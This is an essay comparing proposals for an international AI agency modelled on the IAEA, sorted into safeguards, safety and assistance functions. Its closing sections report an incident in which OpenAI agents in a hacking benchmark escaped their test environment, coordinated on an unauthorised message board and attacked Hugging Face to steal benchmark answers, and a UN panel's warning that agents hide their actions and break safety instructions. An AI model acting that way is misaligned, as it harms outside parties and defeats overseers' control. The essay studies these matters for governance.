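Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, wanted to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, AFP reported on 16 September 2026 in a story carried by Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Tonga nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat and former trade minister of Ecuador. The Lithuanian outlet Lrytas published a fuller version of the AFP interview, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). A-Baki said that humanity's most important tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and to ensure that AI is regulated, and that the United States and China had to reach an understanding about the technology's future.

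Her call is too short to code. She named no agency, and her comparison could support several policies. Applied to AI, it could mean a monopoly for the leading powers, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or a limit on each of them, as in the treaties that capped American and Russian weapons. It could also mean a ban for everyone, which A-Baki would like for nuclear weapons.

A-Baki acknowledged one weakness of the nuclear system, the paralysis of the Security Council, and said that the Secretary-General had the authority to step in. But the Secretary-General cannot impose sanctions or override a veto.

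### Grossi's doubts

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has not joined the calls for a similar system for AI. In an interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti on 7 July 2026, he said he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to cover everything that happens with algorithms in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all together and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading technology companies to get minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

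RIA Novosti's headline described Grossi as opposing "global control" of AI, which is stronger than his quoted words. He did not discuss an IAEA for AI in the published remarks. He objects to governing everything at once. The IAEA does not try to govern all of nuclear physics, and his objection is much weaker against a narrow AI agreement, such as one that requires states to declare their largest data centres.

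His alternative is closest to the safety function, since it relies on common criteria and on companies willing to cooperate. The Russian text's word for "guarantees", *garantii*, is also the Russian term for IAEA safeguards, but he was talking about companies, so he probably meant ordinary assurances. The comparison with Rosatom is imperfect because the Russian state owns Rosatom, so an agreement with its managers is close to an agreement with the government, which is not true of OpenAI or Google.

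Grossi's opinion deserves weight because he runs the IAEA, the organisation that others want to copy. But he also had a political interest. Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) lists him among the candidates to succeed Guterres. Russia, China and the United States can each veto a candidate, so proposing to send inspectors into their AI laboratories would not have helped his campaign.

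### The calls compared

OpenAI's 2023 proposal is the only one of these calls that gives a new body its own power to act on a bad finding.

| Call | Date | Function invoked | Consent assumed | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, *Governance of superintelligence* | May 2023 | Mixed: safety content with the powers of safeguards | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | How states would agree, and whether military projects count |
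| Guterres, remarks to reporters | June 2023 | Unspecified (too short to code) | Member states would have to create the agency | Which of the IAEA's functions he meant |
| UN advisory body, *Governing AI for Humanity* | September 2024 | Mixed: assistance and some safety, with safeguards as a later option | Voluntary participation | What level of risk would justify a stronger institution |
| Altman, New Delhi | February 2026 | Unspecified (too short to code) | None stated | What the body would do to coordinate |
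| Grossi, RIA Novosti interview | July 2026 | Safety, with doubts about any single global system | Cooperation by companies | Which criteria, and who would apply them |
| A-Baki, AFP interview | September 2026 | Unspecified (too short to code) | A US–China understanding | Any body, rule or penalty |
| Altman, Security Council | September 2026 | Safety, with some verification | Agreement between countries | Who would verify compliance, and with what access |
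| Altman, staff meeting | Reported October 2026 | Not a call: he described options | Not applicable | Which option he would ask governments to adopt |
| Guterres, Bridgetown and Security Council | November 2026 | Safety | Agreement by member states | Who would oversee, and whether a state could refuse |
| Bridgetown summit and Call to Action | November 2026 | Mixed: assistance, plus an unspecified initiative on human control | Voluntary funding | Whether recipients would promise anything, and who would restrain developers |
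| Altman and Brockman, call for limits | November 2026 | Mixed: a limit that resembles safeguards, plus a safety review | Agreement between companies | The first limit, who would check it and the penalty |

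## Detailed designs for an AI agency, sorted by function

Scholars who draft a treaty or design an agency over dozens of pages can specify details that a summit speech leaves out, including what the body would do, to whom, with whose consent, and what would happen after a bad finding. Some of their designs have one main function, whatever name they carry, while others mix functions in quite different ways.

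### Designs with one main function

The clearest safeguards design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. Each party promises not to build superintelligence. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so each party also promises to stay within limits that inspectors can check.

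The main limit is on the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a chip performs. The draft bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would therefore ban new training runs as large as those behind some models that people could already download when it was drafted, although people could keep using existing models.

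To enforce the limit, governments would first have to find the chips. The draft forbids keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access, at least at first, because they could not tell from a chip inventory alone whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

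Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on computing would not last without a limit on research. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years and about 4 × 10²¹ after five. The five-year figure is small enough to need no approval. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. By contrast, the Additional Protocol for nuclear safeguards makes states declare certain research on the fuel cycle but does not forbid it.

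The United States and China would lead the coalition and accept its limits, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from compulsory safeguards. They would also check on each other with their own intelligence services, which is closer to Cold War arms control than to the IAEA. The draft denies AI chips and the equipment to make them to states outside the treaty, even though those states would not have consented to any of its terms. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and then escalate to other means of disrupting the project. The IAEA can withdraw its own help and suspend a member's rights, but must leave stronger measures to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

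Miotti and Wasil (2023) had drafted a similar moratorium two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the threshold was 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the level banned in the later draft, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. The campaign group PauseAI would start regulating only at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times higher. AI has no agreed threshold yet comparable to the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use.

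*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) is just as clearly about safety. It draws its lessons from the IAEA's work on nuclear safety rather than its search for diverted material. The subtitle overstates the agency's role, though, by referring to "the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations". Apart from its transport rules, the agency mostly issues standards and leaves regulation to governments.

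*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and cites Cha for two obstacles. Software spreads and changes faster than nuclear material, and private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Both obstacles are smaller for a safety agency than for a safeguards inspectorate. Safety reviewers judge how an organisation works, so they do not need a fixed object to count. The IAEA's review teams also already visit privately owned power stations. Speed would still be a problem, because standards that take years to agree could be out of date by the time they are adopted.

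The main declared purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, is assistance. The Chinese government said it would respond to the needs of developing countries and help narrow the digital divide. The government also mentioned coordinating rules and technical standards, a mild form of safety work, but did not propose inspectors. Making assistance the purpose does not settle what countries would have to promise in return for help, which was the central question in the nuclear bargain.

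### Error, deliberate combination and silence

Most of the other designs mix functions. Whether that is a fault depends on how the mixture came about, and one design can show more than one of the following:

- **Error:** the text credits the IAEA with a task or power it does not have, or files a treaty under the wrong function. Anyone can check this against the Statute and the agreements.
- **Deliberate combination:** the designer knows that the functions differ and chooses to put them in one body. The choice may be unwise, but it isn't a mistake about the IAEA.
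- **Silence:** the text borrows a function without explaining whose consent it rests on or what follows a bad finding. Nothing in it is false, but readers may fill the gap with powers that belong to another function.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) offers one of the fullest designs for an agency explicitly modelled on the IAEA. His International AI Agency would develop "safeguard standards" for the most advanced models, monitor and inspect compliance with them, and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. He quotes Article II of the IAEA Statute and wants the same dual mandate for AI.

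Belfield's version of Article II, however, changes the second half. The Statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. His version would ensure that nobody develops or deploys advanced AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner". An army that trained a well-tested and well-guarded model for choosing bombing targets would meet Belfield's condition but break the Statute's. He has replaced the IAEA's safeguards objective with a safety objective, but still calls it "safeguards".

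He expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. Government AI safety institutes test the next generation of models. (He expected this to happen in 2025.)
2. The institutes share methods, data and staff through their international network.
3. Governments use the series of AI summits to turn good practice into common standards, for instance on risk thresholds and on protecting models from theft.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether companies and states keep to the standards, first by reading what companies publish and later by remote technical checks.
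5. Inspectors try out visits to the largest data centres.

The first three phases are safety work. Belfield writes that an evaluation method agreed among the institutes would be "highly similar to IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", but this confuses safety with safeguards. IAEA safeguards inspectors account for nuclear material and do not assess safety. A shared method for evaluating models would resemble one of the agency's Safety Guides.

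Belfield makes a similar slip when introducing the fourth phase. He says that the IAEA monitors the safety and security of nuclear power stations to ensure that firms and states comply with agreed safeguards. In practice, the agency's safety teams visit only when invited and can only advise. Article XII of the Statute offers some support for his description, since it lists health and safety measures under "Agency safeguards". But that article never covered power stations in general, and Belfield is describing what the agency does at them today.

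The error affects Belfield's argument because the step from the third phase to the fourth is the hardest in his plan. States have agreed to compulsory checks on nuclear material and to voluntary standards on nuclear safety, but not to compulsory IAEA checks on the safety of their power stations. Belfield's agency may still be a good idea, but it could not follow the IAEA's example in policing safety standards around the world.

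Belfield's fifth phase is much closer to real safeguards. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks and check that nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring. Nuclear inspectors do much the same when they check the seal on a can of plutonium. Belfield treats such visits as a distant goal and notes that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, only in the early 1970s. But the IAEA's Statute had given inspectors access to safeguarded projects from the start.

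#### The link to chips

The agency could not punish anyone by itself, so Belfield pairs it with a Secure Chips Agreement, his equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by coming into compliance. Belfield says that the Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise bars exports to states not found to comply with safeguards, but Article III of the treaty requires only safeguards on the material supplied, not a finding that the buyer complies in general. The chip agreement would back safety standards with a trade penalty, which the IAEA's own safety standards have never had.

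Exporting countries would first need to know where the chips were. Belfield proposes a registry that could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The next steps would be a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and random audits to check the records. Later, chips could help to prove their location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than about 300 km away. A slower reply proves less, because network congestion also causes delay.

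Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China. He cites antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure its members that none of them was cutting corners, but it could not tell them anything about China, the country that worries many of them most. He also concedes that the chip agreement might draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly allows some to have a technology and denies it to others.

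### The Non-Proliferation Treaty filed under "nuclear safety"

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in China, and the writing group for its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) drew on experts from Chinese and foreign institutions. The document contains a plainer error in a table of lessons for AI from other fields, where the "Nuclear Safety" row groups the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the two conventions on nuclear accidents. The lesson in that row is a form of governance "both coercive and cooperative".

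Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are coercive and the Convention on Nuclear Safety is cooperative, so each adjective fits part of the nuclear system. None of the four treaties makes reactor safety inspections compulsory, though a reader of the table could easily assume that one does.

The footnotes to the accompanying text also match treaties to the wrong tasks. They cite the emergency convention on accidents for the IAEA's "technical assistance", although that help comes mainly from its technical cooperation programme. They cite the Early Notification Convention for the agency's "authoritative regulatory systems", but that convention requires a state to warn others after an accident and does not regulate plants. Translation may explain part of the confusion, though not the footnote errors. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a heading that looks wrong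 in English may have seemed natural to the Chinese members of the group.

The group's own plan for AI is a platform centred on the United Nations. Its choice of nuclear model there is sounder, because the platform would draw on the peer reviews of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which are a safety mechanism. But the platform would also have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and elsewhere the group calls for emergency arrangements that could suspend hazardous research or halt a dangerous deployment. Peer review gives nobody such a power. The problem here is that the plan leaves open whether a government could refuse such an order.

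Assistance is also a large part of the plan. The group suggests special funds for AI development, bonds, and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building up their technology. In one respect this reverses the nuclear bargain, since it would reward countries for developing AI further, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers technology to states that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

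### Separate institutions and certified countries

In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues instead began with a list of functions and grouped them into four possible institutions. A commission would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, a governance organisation would set standards, a collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a research project would work on safety. Assistance would therefore have its own institution, which would not also have to police the countries it helps.

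The separation is incomplete, however, because the governance organisation would handle both safety and something like safeguards. It would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance with a future agreement. The design leaves open whether countries would consent to that monitoring. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* reports that international leaders suggest variations on this organisation more often than any other model, and it warns the UN against creating an overly broad agency without a specific mandate.

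Another 2023 proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an International AI Organisation certify countries. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, governments would license companies to train models above a certain size, and the organisation would certify governments that met international standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Belfield contrasts this with the agency he proposes, which would monitor companies and data centres directly, though he sees the difference as one of degree. He traces the certification idea to the UN bodies for aviation and shipping and to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

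The closest nuclear parallel is the IAEA's review of national regulators, but a government can decline to invite that review with few consequences. Under Trager's plan, a government that stayed out would lose trade. Aviation offers a precedent, since the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight they judge inadequate. A safety standard can therefore be enforced without being called a safeguard. The plan deliberately combines safety standards with trade pressure and does not depend on a mistaken view of the IAEA. Its main limit is that it covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its armed forces trained any system they wanted.

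### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. National AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused.

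These audits examine safety, but the obligation to accept them resembles standing consent under safeguards. Scholefield and colleagues combine the two because they think the possible harm is too great for voluntary reviews and would cross borders. They add more conventional safeguards to find hidden projects: tracking of chip sales, remote sensing of data centres, and routine or surprise inspections. An international institution might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but each state would remain responsible for enforcement.

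The trigger for a pause is less clear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet a state has to act only if they determine that it does. This leaves it unclear what happens if the tests are inconclusive, which could happen often, since the UK institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. INFCIRC/153 addresses the same problem by letting the IAEA's Board act when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but it would also need to define an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues mention the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met that goal could expect one damaged core a century. No regulator has an established way to calculate such a figure for an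 AI model.

The most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get such access only to models developed in its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results, with an American institute judging American models and a Chinese institute judging Chinese ones. This would be like letting each state count its own plutonium and taking its word for the total. It may be good enough for ordinary safety work, but not between rivals who suspect each other of cheating.

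They describe how the IAEA visits nuclear facilities to assess safety culture, reading documents and interviewing staff, and they use this to support audits of AI developers. They leave out the small but important detail that the host country has to ask for the visit. A reader could conclude that compulsory international audits of safety culture already exist in the nuclear industry.

### Monitoring built into the chip

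Gomes argues for an international body that would be similar to the IAEA in function and would rely on hardware for much of its work. The paper proposes three starting rules for chips with the necessary features. Training runs above a set size would leave a signed record of the computing used. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, so that nobody could secretly copy them. Chips would also have to report regularly that they were following the rules, and a chip that missed its report would lose some capabilities but keep working.

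These rules are a form of safeguards because they produce a record that others can check. For assistance, Gomes suggests that development banks and other donors subsidise such chips for hospitals, farming services and schools in poorer countries. Recipients would then get help and monitoring together, as in the IAEA's early projects. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would do the checking, so that richer countries would not control it alone.

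Unusually, a state could come under the rules without signing a treaty if its companies bought the chips. This makes the system easier to extend, but gives the state less reason to regard the rules as its own.

### How common the mixing is

Hatz's review cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model for AI, including Cha's study and the proposal by Lewis Ho and colleagues. Hatz does not count how many of them mix functions, but lists what supporters hope to take from the agency: promotion of safe use, standards, technical research, safeguards and cooperation. That list covers all three of the IAEA's main functions, so in this literature an "IAEA for AI" is usually more than an inspectorate. Hatz also names four works that deliberately select and combine features of several institutions, so this practice is well established. The review gives no basis for estimating how often scholars make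 outright errors.

Its grouping of the literature suggests one source of confusion. Scholars who study nuclear safety in detail tend to look at national regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and draw lessons for domestic law, while those who design international bodies look to the IAEA. A reader of both groups could easily attribute the national regulator's powers to the international agency.

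Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who say AI is too different from nuclear technology. Scholars can use the comparison to find clearer concepts, learn from failures or make bold proposals thinkable, and none of these uses requires the two fields to match. This is a good defence of Belfield's dual mandate and of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who openly go further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It doesn't excuse a mistake about what the IAEA does, because even a loose comparison needs an accurate account of the agency.

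The table compares the agency and treaty designs.

| Design | Function | Consent | After a bad finding | How it mixes functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Safeguards | Standing for parties; non-parties have no say | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Hardly at all |
| Miotti and Wasil | Safeguards, with some research | Standing, by treaty | Enforcement by a new organisation | Deliberate combination |
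| World AI Cooperation Organization | Mainly assistance | Voluntary membership | None announced | Silence on what recipients would promise |
| Belfield | All three | Standing for members, probably without China | Loss of access to advanced chips | Deliberate combination, with errors about IAEA safeguards |
| World Internet Conference | Safety and assistance, with some coercive powers | Unclear | Possible halt to research or deployment | Error about the nuclear treaties; silence on refusal |
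| Lewis Ho and colleagues | Safety and possible monitoring in one body, assistance in another | Depends on a future agreement | Depends on a future agreement | Deliberate, partial separation |
| Trager and colleagues | Safety, through certified governments | Voluntary, but costly to refuse | Loss of trade | Deliberate combination |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety, with safeguards against hidden projects | Standing, by treaty | The state must pause development | Deliberate combination; silence on the IAEA's need for an invitation |
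| Gomes | Safeguards and assistance | Partly through the purchase of chips | Reduced chip capabilities | Deliberate combination |

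## What is hidden when the functions are run together

If a treaty said only that an international agency's experts may visit large data centres, governments could sign it for different reasons and discover on the first visit that they had understood it differently.

### One data centre, three visits

Suppose the agency sends six experts to a data centre. The owner has declared 20,000 AI chips, but 300 of them are not in the building. In another hall, engineers are testing how well AI agents can hack. They believe the test network has no connection to the internet, but a wrong setting has left a route to it. The experts' mandate determines what they can do about either problem.

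| | Safeguards | Safety | Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invited the team? | Nobody for this visit; the state gave standing consent by treaty | The government, at the company's request | The government, when it applied for help |
| What may it open? | Chip halls, stock records and logs of chip use | Whatever the host agreed to, such as test plans, alarm records and interviews with staff | The equipment, accounts and training records of the project |
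| Who reads the report? | The agency and, if something is wrong, its governing board | The company and the national regulator; others only if the host does not object | The agency, the government and the donors |
| What happens next? | The state explains the gap or risks a finding of non-compliance | The company receives advice, and a smaller team returns if invited | The agency continues, changes or stops the project |

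Under the safeguards mandate, the experts find that 300 chips are missing, and the government has to account for them. The explanation may be innocent, such as a batch sent away for repair. The open network is outside their task. Under the safety mandate, they may well find the wrong setting if the host included the test hall in the review, but they have no declaration to compare with the chips in the racks. If the agency is there to check on 2,000 chips it donated, the experts will notice a gap only if some of the missing chips are among those 2,000.

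A team with only one of the three mandates might not find both problems. But giving the team all three has three drawbacks, which proposals for an "IAEA for AI" seldom mention.

### Intrusiveness against consent

The first argument concerns who will let the team in.

1. A powerful state accepts inspections only if it expects to gain more from them than it gives up.
2. The more inspectors may see uninvited, the more the state gives up in commercial secrets, military secrets and freedom to change its plans.
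3. The states with the most advanced AI have the most to give up, and need the least from an agency.

Conclusion: the more an agency may see uninvited, the fewer powerful states will join it.

The nuclear record broadly fits the idea that states resist intrusive inspections. Roughly 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, but only about 140 have brought the more intrusive Additional Protocol into force. Brazil and Egypt have long declined it. The five recognised nuclear powers let inspectors into only the civilian plants they choose to offer. These numbers are weak evidence about motives, though. Brazil wants to protect its enrichment technology, but it has also objected that the nuclear powers have not disarmed, so intrusiveness is only part of the explanation.

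Arms control between the superpowers gives a better reason to doubt the third premise. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. Each government accepted the other's inspectors because it wanted to send its own. A state with a dangerous rival may therefore gain more from inspections than anyone else.

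This objection refutes the premise as stated, but the exception is narrow. The two sides were scrapping a whole class of missiles, which are large and easy to count, and each side got the same access. The conclusion should therefore be that uninvited access drives powerful states away unless they get equal access to their rivals. An agency that included the United States but not China could not offer that.

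The Chemical Weapons Convention appears to go further. Nearly every country belongs to it, including the United States, China and Russia, and any member may demand a "challenge inspection" that the inspected country has no right to refuse. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, and American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. States may accept a very intrusive rule if they expect that nobody will use it.

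In the imaginary data centre, the safety team asks for less than the inspectors do and can get in more easily. A government that opposes foreign inspectors may still welcome advice on its test network. But if the treaty lets the same experts return uninvited and search the chip halls, the government has to weigh that intrusion before accepting the advice.

### Penalties against frankness

The second argument is about what people tell the team once it is inside.

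1. A visiting reviewer sees only part of how a site works, and learns about many faults from the people who work there.
2. People and companies disclose fewer faults if they expect disclosure to bring punishment.
3. A reviewer who must also report violations can bring punishment on them.

Conclusion: a reviewer with both jobs will hear about fewer faults than one who can only advise.

Aviation provides the best evidence for the second premise. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

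The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised some immunity to pilots who used it. But the FAA could also suspend a pilot's licence, and it soon concluded that more people would report to a different body. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports. NASA removes names before it shares them. The FAA waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

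Denmark's experience is closer to a before-and-after test. In 2001 its parliament made aviation incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports to the Danish air traffic control service rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

There is strong evidence that protection helps to increase reporting, but weaker evidence on how much each feature contributes. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so protection cannot explain the whole increase. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The reporters in both countries were pilots and controllers afraid for their careers, whereas an AI company also has to think about customers, investors and competitors.

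A critic could reply that fear of punishment makes companies look for faults. The history of the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania supports this. The American nuclear industry's own review body had criticised the plant's management in confidence for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the national regulator learned that control room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The company's leadership changed the following year, after the review body had also sent the company a scathing letter.

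Peach Bottom shows that someone must be able to punish, but not that the confidential reviewer should. The American nuclear industry has a separate regulator for that purpose, and aviation regulators punish deliberate violations while protecting prompt reports of honest mistakes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for AI. Companies would have to report near misses, governments would require independent investigations of more serious cases, and a trial "safe harbor" would reward candid, early reports.

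That bargain is harder to offer under safeguards. A company can admit and correct a mistake such as a wrong network setting, but 300 missing chips may be the violation itself. Some leniency is still possible. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. But the Board could not have promised such treatment in advance, because every state would then have known that it could cheat and avoid a finding by confessing.

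Suppose an engineer in the data centre has noticed odd traffic leaving the test network. She is likely to mention it to visitors who can only advise her employer. If the same visitors can also report her country to an international board, a company lawyer will probably sit in on the interview.

### Assistance against control

An agency can also attract members by offering them something, which creates the third difficulty.

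1. Offers of chips, computing time, money or training attract countries that have little AI capacity of their own.
2. Much of this help adds equipment or users that inspectors must then track.
3. The agency's easiest penalty is to stop helping, but part of the help may be what keeps the recipient's systems safe.

An agency that uses assistance to gain control will have more to check as it grows, and it may make a site less safe by punishing the site's owner.

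Giving chips to countries could quickly add to the inspectors' workload. Suppose the agency begins by inspecting 30 data centres that hold 50,000 chips each, or 1.5 million in all, and then gives 500 chips to each of 100 countries. The number of chips rises by about 3 per cent, but the number of sites to inspect rises from 30 to 130. The inspectors could visit the small sites less often, or the agency could offer cloud access instead of chips.

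The studies linking civilian nuclear help to weapons programmes are a further reason for care, even though they leave the cause uncertain.

Withholding assistance as a penalty can fail, as it did with North Korea. On 10 June 1994, during a dispute over inspections, the IAEA's Board suspended all assistance to the country except medical projects. Three days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency. The suspension was not the main cause of the dispute, and North Korea might have left anyway. But the penalty did not get inspectors better access, and the agency lost one of its few working relationships with the country.

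An agency could exempt safety help from any penalty, as the UN Security Council did in 2006 when it restricted the IAEA's projects in Iran but allowed work on safety. An exemption answers the third premise if the safety help is easy to separate, as a visit to correct the setting on the test network would be. But a course on containing dangerous agents also enables a laboratory to test more dangerous ones. The IAEA's Board faced the same kind of problem over safety advice for Iran's Arak reactor. An agency would have to list in advance which help it would never withdraw, and accept that a longer list weakens the penalty.

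Countries that rely on foreign systems have more at stake. According to UN India's *AI explained*, many developing countries depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. Training local auditors would help. If the agency punished a government by withdrawing support for these auditors, hospitals and banks would keep using the same systems with fewer people able to check them.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

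In the summer of 2026 several AI companies had accidents much like the open network in the imaginary data centre. The largest happened while OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, to measure how well its models could turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the models' protections for the test. The agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

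*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the missed warnings. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Another team found related evidence on 27 June, and on 5 July an outage of the message board set off a security investigation. The attack on Hugging Face came on 11 July, and OpenAI needed another week to work out what was happening. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

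By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its agents as the source on 21 July.

A chip count would have found nothing wrong at any point before, during or after the attack, because no chips had moved. Logs of chip use would have recorded training and tests that OpenAI itself had ordered. A treaty that capped training at a low enough level might have prevented the attack by keeping OpenAI from building such a capable model. But if the model was within the limit, an inspector with a perfect chip inventory would have seen nothing wrong.

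Under the safety function, a review team could have checked before the test whether the agents could reach the internet, and whether an alarm seen by one team would reach someone able to stop the run. The second check may have mattered more, since OpenAI had noticed the first signs about six weeks before the attack. But an IAEA-style mission that takes a year or more to arrange could easily have come too late for a new test. A duty to report near misses would have been quicker, if OpenAI had recognised the May sighting as a near miss.

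Existing reporting laws were of limited use. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under European law but warns that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. It is therefore unclear whether a company has to report an accident that happens while it is testing an unreleased model.

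The investigation afterwards clearly depended on OpenAI's consent. The company invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Jackson and Ford report that the three had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier. They received much of the data late. They could not examine the unreleased model that had run 95 per cent of the agents, and they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, itself involved in the incident, to read the records.

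OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in at all, and the visit produced much of what the public knows. But the company decided who came and what they saw. Investigators with standing consent could have set their own dates and demanded the model, though staff might have been more cautious with them. A sensible compromise would reserve compulsory investigations for attacks that reach outsiders, and protect the engineers who report something odd in May.

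### The UN panel reads the evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident on 21 September 2026. The web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the evidence used as the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel carried out no inspection, so it depended on what others were willing or able to reveal. Its work is closer to the UN climate panel's than to anything the IAEA does.

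Its findings still help to show which function was missing. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel names neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A safety reviewer could examine both the site and the training. The panel also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for pooling reports across borders.

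In the same press release, the panel warns that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". By "safeguarding" it means the protections around AI systems, not inspections of states. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) uses "safeguards" in the same sense.

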